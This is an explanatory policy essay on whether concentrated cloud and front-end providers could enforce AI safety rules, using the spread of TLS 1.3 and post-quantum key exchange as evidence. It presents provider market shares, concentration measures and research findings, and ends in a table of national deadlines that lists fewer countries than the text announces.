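# Cloud and front-end providers as enforcement points for AI safety rules: what the concentration of web encryption shows

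## How a few providers can come to control a rule for many users

Most websites and AI services reach their users through machines that belong to other companies. A hosting provider operates the machines that a site runs on. A front-end service, such as Cloudflare, sits between a site's visitors and the site's own server (the origin server) and receives the visitors' connections first. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computing power, including the specialised chips that developers like OpenAI and Anthropic use to train AI models and to run the trained models to answer requests, which is called inference.

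A handful of these companies have so many customers that one company's decision can change how millions of sites behave. The best-measured case is the spread of version 1.3 of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser or app and a server. Version 1.3 was standardised in August 2018 and spread fast, largely because a few providers switched it on.

Some researchers want to use a similar concentration, in computing power, for AI policy. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that regulators can detect, withhold and count the chips behind advanced AI, and that very few companies have the data centres to house them. Governments could therefore use access to computing power to monitor AI development and enforce rules on it. How far the web's experience supports this idea depends on who controls each part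 of the connection between a user and the server that answers.

### One web request and one AI request

When someone types a shop's domain name into a browser, the browser looks up the matching numerical address. If the shop has no front-end service, the lookup returns the origin server's address and the browser connects to that server directly, as Cloudflare's *Secure application delivery design guide* explains. If the shop uses Cloudflare, the lookup returns one of Cloudflare's addresses. The browser connects to a Cloudflare server and lists the TLS versions it supports, and the server picks one. It then decrypts the request and answers from a stored copy of the page if it has one. Otherwise it fetches the page from the origin server and encrypts it for the visitor. Cloudflare's *What is a reverse proxy?* notes that visitors never communicate directly with the origin under this arrangement.

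The browser's maker decides which TLS versions the browser offers, and the shop's owner decides whether to use a front-end service. But whoever runs the TLS endpoint, the machine where the encrypted connection ends, makes the final choice of version. *The Era of TLS 1.3* (Holz, Amann and colleagues, 2019) sorts companies by this power. It groups Cloudflare, the website builder Squarespace and Amazon's cloud together because each controls public endpoints and so can control the version. This slightly overstates Amazon's control, since a customer who rents a bare virtual machine normally installs a web server on it and picks the TLS version without involving Amazon.

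When a travel company's app uses an OpenAI model to answer questions, it sends each question over an encrypted connection to OpenAI's API, the interface for other companies' software. OpenAI (2026) lists Cloudflare, its content delivery network, among the firms that process customer data on its behalf, so a front-end service is part of this path too. OpenAI's software checks which account sent the question, applies that account's limits and passes the text to a model. The model runs on rented chips. In July 2026 OpenAI listed six suppliers of cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras.

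The cloud provider at the end of this path owns the hardware and can end the rental, but it may see very little of what its customer does. AWS designed the system under its rented machines so that no employee can log in to the host or read a customer's memory or stored data. The provider does have billing records and basic measurements of how hard the hardware is working. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that these data are probably enough to tell a large training run from large-scale inference and to estimate how much computation each used. They would not show what the travel company's customers asked.

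The same company could also get a model through Bedrock, a service that AWS uses to sell access to other developers' models. AWS runs these models itself, in accounts that the developers cannot enter, according to its page *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Under the rules in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps all traffic to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days, with an exemption for some business customers, and its staff may read whatever an automatic classifier flags. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only the flagged traffic. Google and Microsoft run comparable services, and Anthropic sells Claude through all three, according to Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*.

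| | Web page behind a front-end service | App using the developer's API | App using a cloud provider's model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the encrypted request | Front-end service | Front-end service, then developer | Cloud provider |
| Runs the machine that answers | Hosting provider, or front-end service for stored copies | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Can read the request | Front-end service and site owner | Developer, and front-end service if it decrypts | Cloud provider, and developer if the customer has agreed to sharing |
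| Can cut off this one site or app | Front-end service or hosting provider | Developer | Cloud provider |

The last row matters most for enforcement. Cloudflare can drop one shop without affecting its other customers. A company that rents chips to OpenAI has OpenAI as its customer, not the travel app, which accounts for only part of the load on those chips. The chip provider could cut off OpenAI to stop the travel app, but that would be drastic because it would also disrupt OpenAI's other customers.

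### From a setting to a safety rule

Written out, the inference from the web to AI runs as follows.

1. A few providers control the endpoints through which many users connect.
2. Each of those providers can change a setting for all its customers at once.
3. A similarly small group of companies runs the machines on which frontier models, the most capable at a given time, do their inference.
4. So cloud providers can enforce safety conditions on frontier AI.

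There is good evidence for the first premise. In *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web*, Akiwate, Habib and colleagues (2025) looked up who served the 10,000 most popular websites in each of 150 countries in May 2023. In every country fewer than 206 providers accounted for 90% of the sites, and Cloudflare was the largest provider everywhere except Japan. The second premise holds for companies that run the endpoint themselves, but much less well for companies that rent out bare machines. On the third premise, Heim, Fist and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was taking place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them.

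The step from premise 2 to the conclusion is a problem because it moves from defaults to enforcement. A default is a setting that a provider applies to its customers unless they change it. Enforcement means refusing, limiting or withdrawing service when a customer breaks a rule. When a front-end service turns on a new TLS version by default, its customers get faster and safer connections for no effort, and a visitor with an old browser falls back to an older version. The provider doesn't have to find out who is complying, and nobody loses service. To enforce a rule, the provider has to learn of a breach, decide that a particular customer committed it, and then turn away a paying customer.

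Bedrock has a default, a power to suspend customers, and a condition of access that falls between the two. The default data-retention setting for new accounts is "inherit", which applies whatever the customer has set at a broader level. According to AWS's *Data retention*, however, certain models are open only to customers who choose a mode that lets AWS keep their inference data and share it with the model's developer. Software can apply this condition to everyone without judging anyone's conduct. AWS may also suspend a customer's access to a model, or to the whole service, for breaking the terms or for failing to answer questions about a suspected breach. A safety rule that works like the data-sharing condition would be far easier to run at scale than one that works like suspension, because the provider checks only once, before granting access.

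Making third parties enforce rules is an old idea. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they could have prevented but neither committed nor chiefly profited from, as with accountants whose clients commit fraud. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes a newer form in which regulators require firms to write inspection rights into their contracts and punish business partners they catch breaking the rules. This is useful to regulators short of money and staff, but Van Loo warns that a badly designed scheme creates a large area of unaccountable authority. Heim, Fist and colleagues draw comparisons with banks and with airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding.

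What might a cloud provider enforce? Four conditions come up repeatedly, and a provider's position decides how much it can do about each.

Verifying customers' identities is the simplest measure. A cloud provider can check its own customers, which is valuable when a stranger rents enough chips to run a powerful model. It is nearly pointless when the customer is OpenAI, because the identities of people using OpenAI's models are in OpenAI's records. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that the case for cloud intermediaries "transfers cleanly to inference", since the companies that allocate training clusters also serve inference requests. Ansari adds that the practical job is different, because training involves a few large customers with long-running jobs, while inference involves a large volume of small requests, many of them generated by software. As evidence that the tools exist, Ansari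 cites four services that already identify accounts and trace requests: Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google's Vertex AI and Bedrock. All four sell access to models rather than renting out bare chips, so the evidence is strongest for enforcement through a model service and gives little support for enforcement by a company that only rents out chips.

Most providers can demand a certificate of pre-deployment testing, but they cannot confirm that a customer ran a particular safety test without seeing its code and data, according to Heim and colleagues. A provider can likewise write a duty to report incidents into its contracts, but it will often have to rely on the customer to admit that something went wrong.

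The two positions differ most on suspension. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, since providers already do it, and they describe milder steps such as slowing a customer's access or stopping a single job. They judged that a provider could not cut off a particular model unless it could observe the customer's code or data. AWS does not face that obstacle on Bedrock, because it installed the model. However, their proposal mainly concerns rented hardware, and its definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell ready-made models, though they allow that the same methods could help there.

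### Five conditions and two measures

Five conditions determine whether a provider can make a rule stick.

- Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that passes through the provider. In Iran the largest web host served 14% of popular sites, so a rule applied by that company alone would have missed the other 86%.
- Visibility is whether the provider can tell that someone has broken the rule. AWS can read a flagged request on Bedrock and cannot read the memory of a machine it has rented out.
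- Ability to act is whether the provider can stop the offender, preferably without stopping everyone else, as when a front-end service drops a single website.
- Incentive is whether the provider gains or loses by acting. Microsoft would have had an obvious reason to hesitate before suspending OpenAI, its partner and a very large customer.
- Substitution is how easily a customer can go elsewhere. Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?* describes a company that already spreads its processing over several cloud providers and by default may route traffic between countries on four continents.

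Coverage and substitution lend themselves to arithmetic. Economists measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the providers:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ is the first provider's share, written as a fraction, and so on. Three providers with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A single monopolist gives 1, and a crowd of tiny firms gives nearly 0. Squaring makes the big firms count for much more than the small ones. The US Department of Justice has treated values below 0.10 as competitive and values above 0.18 as highly concentrated.

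Akiwate and colleagues applied almost the same formula to web hosting, except that they subtract one divided by the number of sites (0.0001 for 10,000 sites). Thailand was the most concentrated country, at 0.3548. Cloudflare served about 60% of its popular sites, which accounts for practically the whole score, since 0.6 squared is 0.36 (slightly above the total because the 60% is rounded). The United States scored 0.1358, of which 0.084 came from its largest provider, with 29% of sites. Iran scored 0.0411. These scores count only the company that visitors connect to directly. If a site sits behind Cloudflare, the method cannot detect who hosts the origin server, so a country could score as concentrated even if its sites were spread across hundreds of different hosts.

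Concentration is in any case only potential. A second measure, the reach of a rule, takes account of what providers do with their position:

R = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ − m

Here f₁ is the share of the first provider's usage that comes from customers it applies the rule to, and m is the share of all activity that escapes the rule by moving elsewhere. Suppose the three providers above are cloud companies and the rule is an identity check. The largest applies it to all its customers, the second to customers who make up 60% of its usage, and the smallest to none. Reach is 0.50 + 0.18 + 0 = 0.68. If customers with 8% of all inference then leave the largest provider for the smallest to avoid the check, reach falls to 0.60. If only the smallest provider had adopted the rule, reach would have started at 0.20, while the HHI would still have been 0.38.

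When all three providers apply the rule to everyone, the sum rises to 1, and m probably shrinks too, since a customer who objects has to leave the group by buying chips or going abroad. This is why Heim and colleagues put so much weight on common standards across providers and agreement between countries. A default also tends to keep m low, because customers rarely leave over a setting that doesn't burden them. But when some customers badly want to avoid a condition, the formula can overstate how well the rule works. Suppose the identity check exists to stop a group responsible for one thousandth of all inference. If exactly that group moves to the provider that does not check, the rule fails completely, even though reach drops only from 0.68 to 0.679.

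## The roll-out of TLS 1.3, 2016 to 2019

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published TLS 1.3 in August 2018 after four years of drafts. It is faster than TLS 1.2 because the browser and server need to exchange only one round of messages, instead of the usual two, before the browser can ask for a page. On a repeat visit, the browser can put its request in its first message. TLS 1.3 also drops several weak encryption methods and requires forward secrecy, which prevents someone who steals a server's long-term key from using it to decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

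Some companies started using drafts of TLS 1.3 long before the standard was finished. In September 2016 Cloudflare switched on a draft for every customer on its Free and Pro plans and let customers on more expensive plans opt in. Firefox and Chrome added experimental support around the same time, and Facebook tested drafts in its own apps.

*Tracking the deployment of TLS 1.3 on the Web* (Holz, Hiller and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest record of what happened next. It extends the 2019 preprint that grouped providers by their control over the TLS endpoint.

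### Three ways of counting

Holz and colleagues combined three sets of data. The first came from scans that began in Aachen in October 2017 and continued from Sydney in May 2019. Their software worked through lists of domain names, about 275 million by the end. It looked up the address for each name, checked whether the port for encrypted web traffic was open, then began a connection with TLS 1.3 as its first preference and recorded which version the server picked. The lists covered .com, .net and .org, newer generic endings such as .xyz, the domains of 54 countries, and the Alexa top million, a ranking of the most visited websites. Scans like these show which version a server will use, but not how much traffic the site gets.

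To measure actual use, they relied on the ICSI Notary, a set of monitors on research networks in North America that had observed more than 400 billion TLS connections since 2012. This traffic came mostly from students and researchers. The third source was Lumen, a privacy app for Android phones, which supplied data on 11.8 million connections made by 56,221 other apps. To protect its users, Lumen excludes traffic from their web browsers.

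By November 2019, 15 months after standardisation, 31% of the Alexa domains with an open HTTPS port supported TLS 1.3, up from about 21% in May. The Notary recorded the new version in 19.5% of connections, and Lumen had recorded it in 16% of app connections a month earlier. Support was lower among less popular sites, at about 9% of .com, .net and .org domains and about 11% of the country domains.

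TLS 1.2 had taken far longer to spread. The IETF finished it in 2008, but the Notary recorded very little of it before mid-2013, and it did not reach half of all connections until 2014. Security fears finally drove its adoption. The 2020 paper credits newly published attacks on older encryption, while *TLS 1.3* (2022), an article Holz wrote for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, puts much more weight on Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance in June 2013. No such scare preceded TLS 1.3, and Holz and colleagues conclude that it spread so quickly mainly because hosting was concentrated.

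The comparison with TLS 1.2 can't by itself show that concentrated hosting sped up the roll-out, because software support for TLS 1.3 arrived much sooner. OpenSSL, the encryption library that most Unix-like servers use, added TLS 1.2 only in 2012, four years after the standard, and Chrome and Firefox followed in 2013 and 2014. Both browsers had working versions of TLS 1.3 before the IETF finished the standard, and OpenSSL added it a month afterwards. TLS 1.3 would probably have spread faster than TLS 1.2 even if hosting had been divided among thousands of small firms.

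The early months also show that Cloudflare's enabling TLS 1.3 for millions of sites had little effect until browsers could use it. In October 2017, 12% of Alexa domains chose a draft of TLS 1.3 when the Aachen scanner offered one, yet the monitors saw practically no TLS 1.3 traffic. In December 2017, over a year after Cloudflare had switched the protocol on for most of its customers, TLS 1.3 made up 0.06% of its connections, according to company figures cited by Holz and colleagues in the preprint. By May 2018 the share had risen to 5% to 6%, because far more browsers and apps had begun offering TLS 1.3 after draft 23 fixed an incompatibility in January. In May, Firefox made it the default and Chrome added it as an option.

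### What each provider did

The breakdown by provider is better evidence for the role of concentration. In May 2019 Cloudflare served 13.5% of the Alexa domains that could complete a TLS connection, but 59.8% of those that supported TLS 1.3. Amazon's shares were 7.5% and 0.8%.

These shares can be converted into the fraction of each company's own sites that had TLS 1.3, which is more informative. The counts in the preprint add up to about 805,000 Alexa domains with working TLS. About 174,300 of them, or 21.7%, had version 1.3.

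- Cloudflare's 13.5% of 805,000 is about 108,700 domains. Its 59.8% of 174,300 is about 104,200. So roughly 96% of Cloudflare's domains had TLS 1.3.
- Amazon's 7.5% of 805,000 is about 60,400 domains. Its 0.8% of 174,300 is about 1,400. So roughly 2% of Amazon's domains had it.

The same steps work for any provider:

provider's adoption rate = (its share of TLS 1.3 domains × 21.7%) ÷ its share of all TLS domains

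The formula gives 43% for Google, close to the 40% that Holz and colleagues report. The table lists these rates alongside the shares of connections that the Notary recorded in the same month.

| Provider | Share of Alexa domains with TLS | Share of Alexa domains with TLS 1.3 | Provider's own Alexa domains that had TLS 1.3 (calculated) | Share of all TLS connections | Share of TLS 1.3 connections |
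|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 13.5% | 59.8% | 96% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 0.8% | 2% | 28.6% | 0.3% |
| Google | 5.7% | 11.3% | 43% | 22.0% | 50.0% |
| OVH | 3.8% | 0.7% | 4% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| GoDaddy | 2.8% | under 0.1% | under 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| DigitalOcean | 1.7% | 0.6% | 8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 1.3% | 0.1% | about 2% | 8.6% | under 0.1% |
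| Squarespace | 1.0% | 4.8% | nearly all | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Facebook | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | too few to calculate | 3.0% | 26.8% |

Outside Cloudflare, only about 70,000 of the roughly 696,000 domains (10%) had TLS 1.3. Whether a site had the new protocol therefore depended heavily on which front-end service its owner had chosen, probably for other reasons and perhaps years earlier. Cloudflare mattered most among moderately popular sites, accounting for 83% of the TLS 1.3 domains in the top 50,000 but 57% in the top 1,000, where Google supplied another 28%.

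The speed of change at each company suggests who made the decision. Squarespace, which builds and hosts sites for people who don't want to manage a server, had no TLS 1.3 before February 2019 and had it on nearly 90% of the scanned domains by March. Hundreds of thousands of site owners would not all change a technical setting in the same few weeks, so Squarespace must have done it for them. At OVH and DigitalOcean, which rent out virtual servers, adoption stayed at about 4% and 8% until the second half of 2019, then rose to nearly 20% at both. Holz and colleagues suggest that customers may have been updating their own machines gradually.

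Amazon and Azure looked more like these server rental firms. By November 2019, about 4% of the Alexa domains on Amazon and fewer than 2% of those on Azure had TLS 1.3. This was partly because some customers ran their own web servers on rented machines and had not updated them. The scans cannot distinguish these customers from those who used an endpoint that Amazon or Microsoft ran. In either case, these very large providers did not increase adoption, and their low rates pulled down the average.

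GoDaddy is harder to excuse, since much of its business is ordinary website hosting. It served 15.2% of the .com, .net and .org domains with working TLS, more than any other company in the table, and practically none of them had version 1.3 in May or in November. By the preprint's counts, GoDaddy had about 9.8 million of these domains, while only 7.8 million domains in the three zones had TLS 1.3 at the time, across all providers. If GoDaddy had done what Squarespace did, the total would have more than doubled. Concentration magnifies the effects of large companies' choices, including their inaction.

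### Domains and connections

Cloudflare received a small share of TLS 1.3 connections, although its 59.8% figure makes it look like a chokepoint, a place that so much activity passes through that whoever controls it can set the terms. In May 2019, it received 6.9% of the TLS 1.3 connections that the Notary observed, compared with 50.0% for Google and 26.8% for Facebook. Across all TLS versions, it received 1.3% of connections.

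The two counts differ so much because a scan gives a hobbyist's blog the same weight as Google's search page. Cloudflare's free plan had attracted an enormous number of small sites, some of which hardly anyone visited, while Facebook had very few domains and a great many users. A domain count is the right measure of how many site owners a provider can affect. Connections are a better guide to how many interactions a rule would touch, though an imperfect one, since one person scrolling through an app can open dozens of them.

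The connection shares also depend on where they are measured. In spring 2019, Holz and colleagues found that Facebook received 61% of TLS 1.3 connections from one large American campus and Google only 8%. At an Australian university, Google received 52% and Facebook 25%. Cloudflare was below 10% at both. However, the three companies' combined share varied little: 79% at the American campus, 83% in Australia and 84% across the whole Notary in May. The three companies therefore seem to have received most TLS 1.3 connections, but their ranking is much less certain.

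The two counts also differ for Amazon, which accounted for 7.5% of Alexa domains but received 28.6% of all monitored TLS connections. Azure received another 8.6%, so more than a third of connections went to two companies whose servers almost never used TLS 1.3. A regulator who picked enforcement points from a list of domains would have put Cloudflare first and might well have overlooked Azure. A regulator could easily make the same mistake with AI by counting the apps or customers a cloud provider serves instead of measuring how much inference runs there.

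### Controlling both ends

Facebook had an advantage over Cloudflare because it wrote both the app on the user's phone and the software on the server. When the app opens a connection, it lists the numbers of the protocol versions it can use. From early 2017, Facebook's apps included private version numbers that no outside browser would recognise. The company told Holz and colleagues that these numbers referred to the official drafts, which were unchanged except for the label.

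The private label let Facebook's servers distinguish its own apps from other clients. They could use a new draft with the apps and the public versions with browsers. Because outsiders never received the private version, Facebook would not have to withdraw a draft from its servers if it clashed with someone else's software. Facebook could also replace one draft with another quickly. In April 2018 its version of draft 23 accounted for 49% of the TLS 1.3 connections that Lumen observed. A month later that share was down to 0.1%, and Facebook's version of draft 26 was at 47%. By the time the IETF published the standard in August, Facebook was reporting that more than half of its traffic worldwide used TLS 1.3.

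Google was in a similar position because it ran both Chrome and its own services, and it used this for short trials of TLS 1.3 in 2016 and 2017. Most Android apps leave their encryption to the operating system, so when Google made TLS 1.3 the default in Android 10 in September 2019, those apps got it without their developers changing anything. Amazon and Microsoft, as cloud hosts, controlled only the server end, which Holz and colleagues describe as a competitive disadvantage in planning a roll-out.

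In AI, the closest equivalent to Facebook is a developer that runs its own chat app and model. A cloud provider that rents chips to that developer is in a weaker position than Cloudflare was in 2016, because it doesn't control the app and usually doesn't control the endpoint.

### Regional hosts

Adoption of TLS 1.3 varied widely between countries. In August 2019, the share of TLS-enabled domains that had version 1.3 ranged from 80% for the Central African Republic to 3.3% for Japan. The top two, the Central African Republic and Tokelau, are unusual cases. Both give away domain names for free, and Cloudflare served most of these domains, probably because its basic service was also free.

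Next came Denmark with 53%, Ukraine with 43%, Slovakia with 42% and Sweden with 39%. In all four countries, more than 90% of domains were with none of the eleven large providers that Holz and colleagues had singled out, and local hosting companies drove the adoption. In Sweden the rate rose from 4.5% in May to 38.6% in August, and one company, one.com, accounted for 86% of the domains with TLS 1.3, or 33% of all Swedish domains. Since one.com hosted about a third of all Swedish domains, it had evidently switched on TLS 1.3 for nearly all its customers. In Slovakia one provider accounted for about 75% of the adoption, and in Ukraine two did. In the APNIC article Holz calls this pattern hierarchical centralisation, meaning that a country can have dominant hosts of its own beneath the global ones.

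Countries that used Cloudflare more tended to have more TLS 1.3, but the relationship was too weak for Cloudflare alone to have determined adoption. Holz and colleagues tested it across the 54 country domains with Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently the country with more Cloudflare in each pair also has more TLS 1.3, from −1 (never) to 1 (always). They got 0.30, which means that the two rankings agreed for about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. After they removed the two free-domain countries and the four with strong local hosts, a different measure of correlation gave 0.56. Squaring that gives about 0.31, so Cloudflare's share was associated with nearly a third of the variation among the remaining 48 countries. The higher figure depends on leaving out the four countries with strong local hosts, which fit this pattern worst.

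In the countries at the bottom of the list, including France and Japan, hosting was spread over many companies and Cloudflare served under 4% of domains. No one could turn on TLS 1.3 for a large part of any of these countries at once.

*Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* by Habib, Ruth and colleagues (2025), the final version of the 150-country hosting study, shows how far one company could reach in each country. Based on its figures, a default set by Cloudflare alone could affect 60% of popular sites in Thailand but only 14% in Iran. The figures suit this purpose because the study counts the company that answers the visitor, and that company usually picks the TLS version.

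Iran's low figure reflects a separate local industry. Regional providers served 68% of Iran's popular sites, compared with 12% in Trinidad and Tobago. In Bulgaria, a local company, SuperHosting.BG, hosted 22% of popular sites, a close second to Cloudflare, yet Akiwate and colleagues note that studies based on global totals had missed firms like it. Habib concludes in *Characterizing Internet Centralization vs Regionalization* that when major providers roll out a new protocol, in many countries it reaches only a modest fraction of the sites people use.

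These differences also affect who could impose rules on hosting companies. American providers hosted the largest share of popular sites in all of the 150 countries except Iran, Czechia, Russia, Hungary and Belarus. An American rule for hosting companies would therefore have had some force almost everywhere, though it would have been weakest in several of the countries where the US government might most want it to apply.

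When Habib and colleagues repeated their measurements in May 2025, Cloudflare's share had risen by 3.8 percentage points on average and had fallen in only four countries, including Russia. In Brazil it rose from 36% to 46%.

### Why nobody resisted

There is good evidence that a few providers produced most of the early adoption of TLS 1.3. This supports the first two premises of the argument from the web to AI: some companies run the endpoints for very many sites, and they can change a setting for all of them at once. But in November 2019, four out of five monitored connections and more than two thirds of the popular domains still used an older version. The providers had given the new protocol to a large minority, on terms that would be hard to copy for a safety rule, but had not imposed a rule on the majority.

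Of the five conditions, only coverage limited the result. By the reach formula, TLS 1.3 had a reach of about 0.22 among popular domains in May 2019. Cloudflare alone supplied 0.13 of this 0.22 (a 13.5% share multiplied by a 96% adoption rate). Presumably no customers left because their connections became faster, so the formula needs no deduction for departures.

Cloudflare had visibility and the ability to act with almost no effort, since it chose the TLS version itself. It also had an incentive to adopt TLS 1.3. Holz and colleagues think the large providers probably wanted the better performance and security, which are what a front-end service sells. Each of these conditions would be harder to meet for an identity check or a testing requirement, and substitution would no longer be a formality.

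The protocol's designers also tried hard to avoid breaking existing systems. They originally planned for browsers to announce the new version in the existing version field. In trials, Google found that some servers, and some of the devices that companies and schools use to inspect traffic, dropped the connection when they received a version number they did not recognise. Chrome and Firefox withdrew support for a while. The IETF's working group then changed the protocol to work around the faulty equipment. From draft 16 onwards, the browser puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the old field and lists the versions it supports in an extension, which older software ignores. Draft 22 changed the server's reply in the same way.

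This episode shows the limits of the providers' power. Google, Mozilla, Facebook and Cloudflare together could have shipped the original design and let the faulty devices fail, which would have forced their owners to replace them. But ordinary users would suddenly have been unable to load pages, and some would have blamed the browser. So the companies changed the design to work with badly written software in offices and schools. Providers enforcing an AI safety rule can't always make that kind of concession, because the rule is sometimes meant to stop a customer from doing something that worked the day before.

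Cloudflare first made TLS 1.3 the default on its cheaper plans and left it optional on the more expensive ones. When it made the protocol the default on those plans too, in May 2018, the share of its domains with TLS 1.3 rose by only six percentage points. Holz and colleagues suggest that either few customers were on those plans or many of them switched it off again. The 96% calculated above suggests the first explanation, at least for the Alexa list as a whole, because nearly all customers had the protocol a year later, so few can have switched it off. The pattern may differ among the top 1,000 sites, where adoption rose and then fell during 2019, largely because of a drop at Cloudflare.

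The kinds of site that adopted TLS 1.3 fit this reading, since the default worked best on people who had no strong opinion about it. In the APNIC article, Holz reports that a year after standardisation about 45% of adult sites among the top 100,000 had TLS 1.3, compared with around 15% of banking and finance sites and around 5% of government sites. Holz and colleagues note that organisations in the slow groups tend to be bound by compliance procedures. Online shops were also slow, perhaps because a shop loses money if an upgrade locks out even a few customers.

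### The stragglers since 2019

Adoption kept growing after the first burst. Using data from desktop Firefox, Birghan and van der Merwe found in *A Client-Side Seat to TLS Deployment* that TLS 1.3 passed half of all TLS connections in October 2020 and reached 57% in November 2021. The main version of Firefox had over 200 million users, so this sample is much broader than the Notary's and the two series aren't strictly comparable.

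By 2026 the companies that had been slow to adopt TLS 1.3 were lowering the average less than before. Chou and Cao (2026), in *Network Impact of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes*, mainly studied the overhead of post-quantum encryption, but they also counted protocol versions on the network of an American supercomputing centre for 24 hours in April 2026. They found TLS 1.3 in 85% of the connections to content delivery networks (companies that, like Cloudflare, answer visitors from servers close to them) and 76% of those to other servers. They sorted servers by the owner of the network address, which is imprecise, and put the big clouds in a separate group, so these figures don't show how far Amazon has moved to TLS 1.3.

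The nine-point gap is much smaller than the gap in 2019, when 96% of Cloudflare's popular domains had TLS 1.3, compared with 10% of popular domains elsewhere. This holds even allowing for the 2019 study having counted domains and the later one connections. Concentrated providers seem to have brought the change forward by several years for the sites they served. Other sites adopted TLS 1.3 more slowly, presumably as their owners upgraded to server software that included it. Nearly eight years after the standard was published, about a quarter of connections to servers outside the delivery networks and clouds still did not use it.

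In 2026, ten years after Cloudflare first switched on TLS 1.3, it still accepted requests that used TLS 1.2. TechnologyChecker's *HTTP Protocol Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reproduces the company's figures for July to September. TLS 1.3 carried 72.7% of requests, and QUIC, a newer transport protocol with TLS 1.3 built in, carried another 21.2%. The remaining 6.1% used TLS 1.2, with shares above 10% in Russia and China and below 4% in Japan. Cloudflare's side has supported TLS 1.3 almost everywhere since 2019, so most of these requests probably come from old devices and automated programs. A default can do little more to reduce their share. Refusing them would be enforcement, which browser makers have used against older protocol versions.

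## The move to post-quantum encryption, 2022 to 2026

When a browser opens a TLS connection, it first agrees with the server on a secret key to encrypt everything that follows. For years most browsers and servers used X25519 for this, which relies on a problem about elliptic curves that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time but a large quantum computer could. Nobody has built one big enough, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once somebody does, so websites have to change the key exchange years ahead. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised a replacement, ML-KEM. It relies on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. In a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768, the browser and server carry out both exchanges and combine the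 results into one key, so an attacker has to break both.

New mathematics from Anthropic on lattice problems has not made post-quantum encryption unsafe. According to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), the attacks would need quantum computers that do not exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy.

The hybrid key exchange works only in TLS 1.3, so a provider that had already moved its customers to TLS 1.3 could add it in the same way. Cloudflare (2026) reports that in 2022 it enabled post-quantum encryption for every website and API it served, two years before NIST finished the standard.

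### Who switched it on

Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how far post-quantum encryption had spread. They scanned the top million domains in a ranking based on links between websites, from 11 places around the world, in July 2025, November 2025 and March 2026. The scans took more than 2 billion handshakes, the opening exchanges of TLS connections. In one handshake, they offered the server every key exchange method their software supported and recorded which one it chose. In others, they offered one method at a time to find out what else the server would accept.

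A total of 684,494 domains completed a TLS 1.3 handshake from all 11 places in all three rounds. Of these, 31.3% used the hybrid in July 2025, 47.4% in November 2025 and 49.2% in March 2026. These figures exclude 74,585 domains that did not accept TLS 1.3 and so could not use the hybrid. Including them would lower the March figure to about 44%.

Dubey and Varshney (2026), in *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet*, got almost the same result by a different method. They loaded 32,011 sites in Chrome, nearly all from a global popularity ranking, and found the hybrid on 49.3% of them.

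The post-quantum hybrid spread faster than TLS 1.3, which had reached 31% of popular domains 15 months after its standard was published. The hybrid had reached 47% at the same point, but that is a share of only the sites that already supported TLS 1.3.

To find out who had made the change, Wickramasinghe and colleagues identified the company at each TLS endpoint by comparing the server's address with the published address ranges of companies such as Cloudflare and Fastly, another content delivery network. Where that failed, they checked domain-name records, the server's response headers and the registered owner of the network. They then estimated who managed each site's encryption settings. They labelled a site provider-managed if it sat behind a content delivery network or shared its address with many others, and owner-managed if it had an address largely to itself and a certificate that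 matched its own domain. These labels are informed guesses, and 9% of domains fitted neither.

Providers managed 61% of the domains and 94% of those with the hybrid. Owners managed 30% of the domains and under 5% of those with the hybrid. That works out to adoption rates of about 76% for provider-managed domains and 7.5% for owner-managed ones. Cloudflare and Fastly together served nearly 70% of all the domains with the hybrid. Owners could have adopted it too, since OpenSSL had included ML-KEM since April 2025, almost a year before the last scan.

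The timing also suggests that providers were responsible, as it did when Squarespace adopted TLS 1.3. About 110,000 domains gained the hybrid between July and November 2025, but fewer than 13,000 did in the next four months. The later scans found more use of the hybrid on Amazon's CloudFront delivery network, Squarespace and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com.

Customers had little reason to object to the hybrid, which did not increase the median handshake time across 328,290 domains that supported both methods. No domain that adopted it later dropped it. However, the hybrid did not displace older, weaker methods. Wickramasinghe and colleagues compared domains at the same providers and found that 73.6% of those with the hybrid still accepted at least one outdated encryption method, against 49.9% of those without it. Among owner-managed domains, the share was lower for those with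 the hybrid (46.9%) than for those without it (52.6%). An owner who adopts the hybrid is probably modernising the whole server, whereas a provider adds the new method and keeps the old ones so that old browsers still work.

### Deadlines and priority sectors

Governments had been drawing up their own timetables. Wickramasinghe and colleagues compared the policies of seven countries and the European Union, then scanned up to 10,000 popular domains and 1,000 government domains for each. The table gives the target dates from these policies for the six countries with the clearest results.

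| Country | Target date | Popular domains using the hybrid, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2035 | 57% |
| Australia | 2030 | 53% |
| United Kingdom | 2035 | 45% |
| India | 2035 | 40% |
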